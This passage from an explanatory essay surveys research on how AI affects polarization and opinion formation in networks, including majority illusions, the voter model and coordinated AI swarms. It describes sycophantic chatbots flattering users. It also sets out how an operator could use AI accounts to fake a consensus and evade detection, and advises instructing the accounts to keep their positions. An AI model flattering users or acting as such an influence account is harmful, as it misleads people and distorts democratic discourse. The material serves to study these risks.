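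People in those experiments preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased. That is a problem for an AI like Rodrigo's Oracle, which unites people only if they keep listening to answers they disagree with. But people may want only so much flattery, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less enjoyable and less useful than the standard one.

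AI can also change how divided people feel without changing their opinions. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans talk to a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican. When the chatbot was from the other party but agreed with them, people's gap in warmth between the parties was 5.3 points smaller than when an agreeing chatbot was from their own party, and they thought the parties were closer together on the issue. A disagreeing chatbot from their own party also narrowed the warmth gap, mostly by making people cooler towards their own side. Neither conversation changed people's own positions, and almost all the effects had disappeared a month later.

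Effects on conversations between people are harder to measure. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, by enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their side. Comments also became less toxic, including those probably written without AI.

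Comments that seemed AI-assisted tended to echo the post they replied to. This softened disagreement in replies to the other party but reinforced the shared view in replies to the writer's own party, and the second effect was stronger. An agreeable AI can therefore divide a forum whose members mostly reply to their own side.

The evidence that AI caused the division is suggestive. Wang and colleagues had to infer AI use from features such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. They also measured political slant by matching phrases in the comments to speeches in Congress. If AI makes ordinary people write more like politicians, their comments could look more partisan even if their opinions hadn't changed.

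## Hubs, sparse links and AI accounts

People often judge how common an opinion is by how many people around them hold it. This can mislead them even when everyone they know is honest, because many people count the opinion of the same well-connected person. AI accounts can make this worse, since one operator can control what thousands of them say.

### Seeing a false majority

Someone is under a majority illusion if most of their contacts hold one view while most of the population holds the other. *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (Schierreich and Schlotter, 2026) gives an example with ten people, four of whom support banning cars from the town centre and six of whom oppose it. Each supporter knows the other three supporters and at most two opponents. Each opponent knows one supporter and nobody else. All ten therefore see a majority for the ban, although most of them oppose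 it.

The illusion can also change opinions. If everyone adopted the view of most of their contacts, all ten would support the ban after one round. DeGroot averaging distorts the result less. If people split their attention equally among their contacts, the supporters have 75% of the influence because they have 18 of the network's 24 contacts. If support counts as 100 and opposition as 0, the group settles on 75 instead of 40.

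The result depends on who holds which view. If the four people in the middle opposed the ban and four of the six others supported it, everyone would correctly see a majority against it.

Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, simulated the effect in networks of 10,000 people, a few of whom had very many contacts. In the most unequal networks, a view held by 5% of people could look like the majority view to 60–80% of the network. The illusion was stronger when the people holding the view had more contacts, and when well-connected people were linked mostly to people with few contacts. In a real network of political blogs, a view held by 20% of blogs could look like the majority view to 60–70% of them. Because the researchers assigned these views themselves, the figures show how misleading a network can be but don't measure how often people are misled.

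### Which networks prevent it

If everyone can see everyone else, nobody can be under the illusion. The illusion also can't affect half the population if people stand in a circle and see only their two neighbours. Each person under the illusion needs two neighbours from the minority, and each member of the minority has only two neighbours. The people under the illusion therefore can't outnumber the minority, which is less than half the population.

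A majority can still look like a minority when everyone has the same number of contacts. Venema-Los, Christoff and Grossi (2025), in *On the graph theory of majority illusions*, work out when most members of such a network can be misled this way. The smallest case with three contacts each has ten people. Suppose six support a policy and four oppose it. Each opponent knows three supporters, while each supporter knows two opponents and one other supporter. All six supporters then wrongly think they are in the minority. But since everyone has the same influence, DeGroot averaging still settles on the correct figure of 60% support.

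The illusion is much less common when people's opinions are unrelated to their positions in the network. Venema-Los and colleagues randomly assigned opinions to 4,039 people in a real Facebook network. In a typical trial, about 4% of them saw a false majority, but in about 2% of trials most of them did.

Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026) prove in *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* that, as a random network grows, the chance that most people see a false majority among their contacts shrinks to zero. The proof requires that opinions are independent and not evenly split, and that almost no pairs of people know each other or share a contact. The second condition rules out a network in which everyone's only contact is the same central person. If that person holds the minority view, everyone else sees a false majority.

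Even in a large network, most people can misjudge which view is in the majority if opinions depend on how many contacts people have. Venema-Los and colleagues modelled a network with a few extremely well-connected people and gave one view to everyone with more than ten contacts. At most about 21% of people held that view, but as the network grew, it became almost certain that most people would see it as the majority view. They chose extreme settings to keep the proof simple. When links formed at random and nobody was so well connected, a similar rule for assigning views did not mislead most people in large networks.

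A representative poll avoids the illusion because it doesn't count people more often for having more contacts.

### When more links carry less information

More links can also make people less accurate when they learn from each other in sequence. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) models people who each have some private evidence and see what some earlier people concluded. These people wrongly assume that each earlier person relied only on private evidence, so they add up the conclusions as if they were independent.

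Suppose Ann has misleading evidence and the four people after her have good evidence. In the table, evidence for the truth is positive and evidence for the error is negative. The pieces of evidence are independent, so they can be added, and the correct total is +2.5.

| Person | Own evidence | Belief if they hear only the previous person | Belief if they hear everyone before them |
|---|---|---|---|
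| Ann | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Bob | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cy | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Dee | +1 | +1.5 | −2 |
| Eve | +1 | +2.5 | −4 |

When each person hears only the previous one, there are four links, and Eve's belief counts everyone's evidence exactly once. When each person hears everyone before them, there are ten links, and Cy counts Ann's evidence twice, once from Ann and once through Bob. Eve counts it eight times, so Ann gets half of the total weight and Eve ends up confident of the wrong answer.

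In the general model, q is the weight people give to each earlier person's conclusion. It plays much the same role as the chance of seeing that person at all. With σ as the amount of noise in each person's evidence and Φ as the standard normal distribution function, the chance that a long sequence of people settles on the error is:

Φ(−√((q + 2)/q) / σ)

The fraction (q + 2)/q is the effective number of sources. At q = 1, a million people end up only as reliable as three who pool independent evidence.

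| Link density q | Effective number of sources | Chance of error, stronger evidence (σ = 1) | Chance of error, weaker evidence (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.25 | 9 | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| 0.75 | 3.7 | 2.8% | 16.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 4.2% | 19.3% |

Even in the densest network, people do better than they would alone, but they become almost certain of their answer, whether it is right or wrong.

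Density doesn't have this effect in large DeGroot networks, where people average beliefs instead of adding them up. Repetition therefore doesn't make them more confident. Good mixing diluted the influence of forceful individuals in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, but here stronger links between two separate groups make an error more likely, because the groups gather less independent information before they influence each other.

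Dasaratha and He tested the prediction with 260 groups of 40 people, who took turns guessing the answer to a two-option question. Each person had private evidence and a chance of seeing each earlier guess, which was 25% in sparse networks and 75% in dense ones. In the sparse networks, the last eight people were right 12.6% more often than people who saw no one else's guesses, compared with 5.7% more often in the dense networks. The researchers had chosen this measure in advance, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.024). They also show that fully rational people wouldn't have produced such a large difference.

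Density had no significant effect on accuracy across all 40 people, because early guessers did better in the dense networks, where they could see more guesses before much repetition had built up. The experiment is therefore good evidence that dense links can waste information over time, but not that people should ignore each other.

If people respond to posts in the same way, an AI account gains most by posting first. In the table, Ann could be such an account, and her false claim would outweigh four people's good evidence without any further posts.

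### Accounts that never change their minds

AI accounts can also keep posting the same opinion however people respond. The voter model is a simple way to study this. Everyone in the model holds one of two views, and each person who is open to change repeatedly copies the view of a randomly chosen contact. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, add members who never change their view. *Speaking of Opinions* (2026) interprets such fixed influences as social media bots.

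Suppose 30 accounts always support a policy, 10 always oppose it, and S other people are undecided, N of whom currently support it. The number of supporters stops changing on average when as many people switch one way as the other:

(S − N)(N + 30) = N(S − N + 10)

The terms for undecided people copying each other cancel, leaving 30(S − N) = 10N. So N/S = 30/40, and 75% of undecided people support the policy in the long run, however many there are.

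The calculation assumes complete mixing, meaning that everyone is equally likely to copy anyone else, including the accounts. Approaching the long-run result can also take a very long time. If each person copies someone once per round, closing half the gap to 75% takes about 18 rounds with 1,000 undecided people, but about 17,000 rounds with a million, which is 47 years at one round a day.

Accounts that many people follow work much faster. If each of the million people had 50 human contacts and also followed all 40 accounts, 44% of what they copied would come from the accounts, and half the gap would close in under two rounds. A few accounts therefore seriously threaten a large population only if many people follow them.

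The 75% result also depends on people always copying the view they encounter. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) includes a model in which people sometimes adopt the opposite view. By its formula, if people did this 1% of the time under complete mixing, average support would fall to about 66% with 1,000 undecided people and 50.5% with 100,000.

The number of accounts matters as well as their ratio. With 3 accounts against 1, average support is still 75%, but it fluctuates widely because people copy each other much more than they copy the accounts. If the view with three accounts is true, the majority in a large population is right only 87.5% of the time. If people copied only the accounts, their votes would be independent and the majority would almost certainly be right. With 30 accounts against 10, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, even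 though people still copy each other.

In Braha and de Aguiar's simulations, networks with hubs made the majority less accurate, because many people copied the same well-connected individuals. Networks with mostly local links made the majority more accurate. In the experiments on centralized human groups described earlier, the result also depended heavily on whether the central person happened to pull the group towards the truth.

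### Faking a consensus

An operator can combine repetition with the majority illusion. Suppose each person follows 20 people, 8 of whom support a policy. If each person also follows five AI accounts that support it, they see 13 supporters out of 25, a majority. The same five accounts could create this apparent majority for a thousand people or a million, if everyone followed all five.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that coordinated AI accounts could fake consensus on a large scale. One operator could run thousands of accounts with different personalities, place them in separate communities and adjust their messages based on what works. Readers would take the apparent agreement both as a sign of what their peers believe and as independent evidence. But the accounts would all express the operator's view, so together they would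 provide only one independent opinion. Future AI systems trained on these posts might also learn from the false consensus.

This is mainly an argument about what could happen. Schroeder and colleagues call malicious swarms imminent, and most of the AI cases they cite involve something other than swarms, such as deepfakes during the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India, and fabricated news outlets. The secret Reddit experiment described earlier tested how persuasive individual AI accounts were, not whether many of them could create a false majority.

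The best-documented large operation in their paper relied on human labour. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a Twitter campaign aimed at Americans. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, so a user in that group saw about 230 times as much of it as the average user outside the group. This was far from complete mixing, and most people saw too little of the content for it to look like a consensus. Researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout.

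Schroeder and colleagues blame the campaign's limited reach on human labour, blunt messages and slow adjustment, and expect AI to remove those limits. AI reduces the labour needed to write varied posts and reply to everyone. It is less clear that it would get the posts more attention, since the AI-assisted operations in the OpenAI report mentioned earlier got very little.

Detection may become harder because existing methods mostly look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, such as by posting the same text at the same time, and AI accounts can vary their wording, schedules and personalities. Schroeder and colleagues propose looking instead for groups of accounts whose opinions shift together, and testing detectors against simulated swarms before elections. Accounts faking a consensus may leave this pattern because they have to push in the same direction, but real people also change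 their views together after a major news event.

Even a fairly accurate detector could do harm by flagging real people. Suppose 1% of 100,000 accounts are AI, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of people. It flags 900 AI accounts and 1,980 people, so more than two thirds of the flagged accounts belong to people. Removing every flagged account could silence genuine opinions. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that people might accuse real users of being bots to discredit them, or stop trusting strangers online altogether. Society would then lose information even if the fake accounts persuaded nobody.

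### Networks of language models

If AI accounts talk to each other, their own biases can matter more than the opinions they start with. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) put 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash into networks and had them discuss topics such as Bitcoin, euthanasia and remote work for 80 rounds. They told each copy whether to start for, against or neutral, and in most experiments also told it how much weight to give its own opinion.

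The copies usually came close to agreement, but DeGroot averaging correctly predicted whether they would end up for, against or neutral only 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. On Bitcoin, groups that started mostly in favour could end up against it, while on veganism, groups drifted towards support. DeGroot averaging did predict how quickly the copies would agree, and better-connected networks converged faster.

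A small shared lean can explain this. Suppose a group's average rises by 2 points each round, whatever the members say to each other. The average reaches 100 after 35 rounds if it starts at 30, and after 15 if it starts at 70. The lean works like a fixed source, although no member of the network has a fixed opinion.

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured such leans in eight small open models. In 73,080 controlled exchanges, each model stated its confidence in a claim, saw another opinion and answered again. The models often moved past the other opinion or away from it, which averaging the two opinions can't produce. Dhayalkar then used these measurements to simulate networks of 10,000 agents. The pattern of links explained almost none of the differences in final opinions.

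For four of the eight models, the simulated populations mostly came to believe false claims. Real groups of 12 agents gave similar results. Groups using Qwen2.5-7B ended up 73% confident in false claims on average, compared with 14% for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size. For four of the models, raising the initial average confidence by 10 points still raised the final average by about 2 to 5 points. These figures may not apply to today's leading models, which are far larger than any of the eight.

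Agents with fixed opinions also had less influence than the voter model would suggest. Dhayalkar made up to 10% of the simulated agents permanently 95% confident in one answer. Under simple copying with complete mixing, they would have moved the others about 95% of the way to their level of confidence within the simulation's 30 rounds. Instead they moved the final average by at most 15 points and mostly prevented the others from agreeing.

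Neither study included people, so the results don't show how a network of humans and AI accounts would behave. They suggest that an operator who let AI accounts influence each other freely could end up promoting the AI model's own lean instead of the intended message. The operator could avoid this by instructing every account to keep its position, which would make the accounts behave more like the committed members of the voter model.
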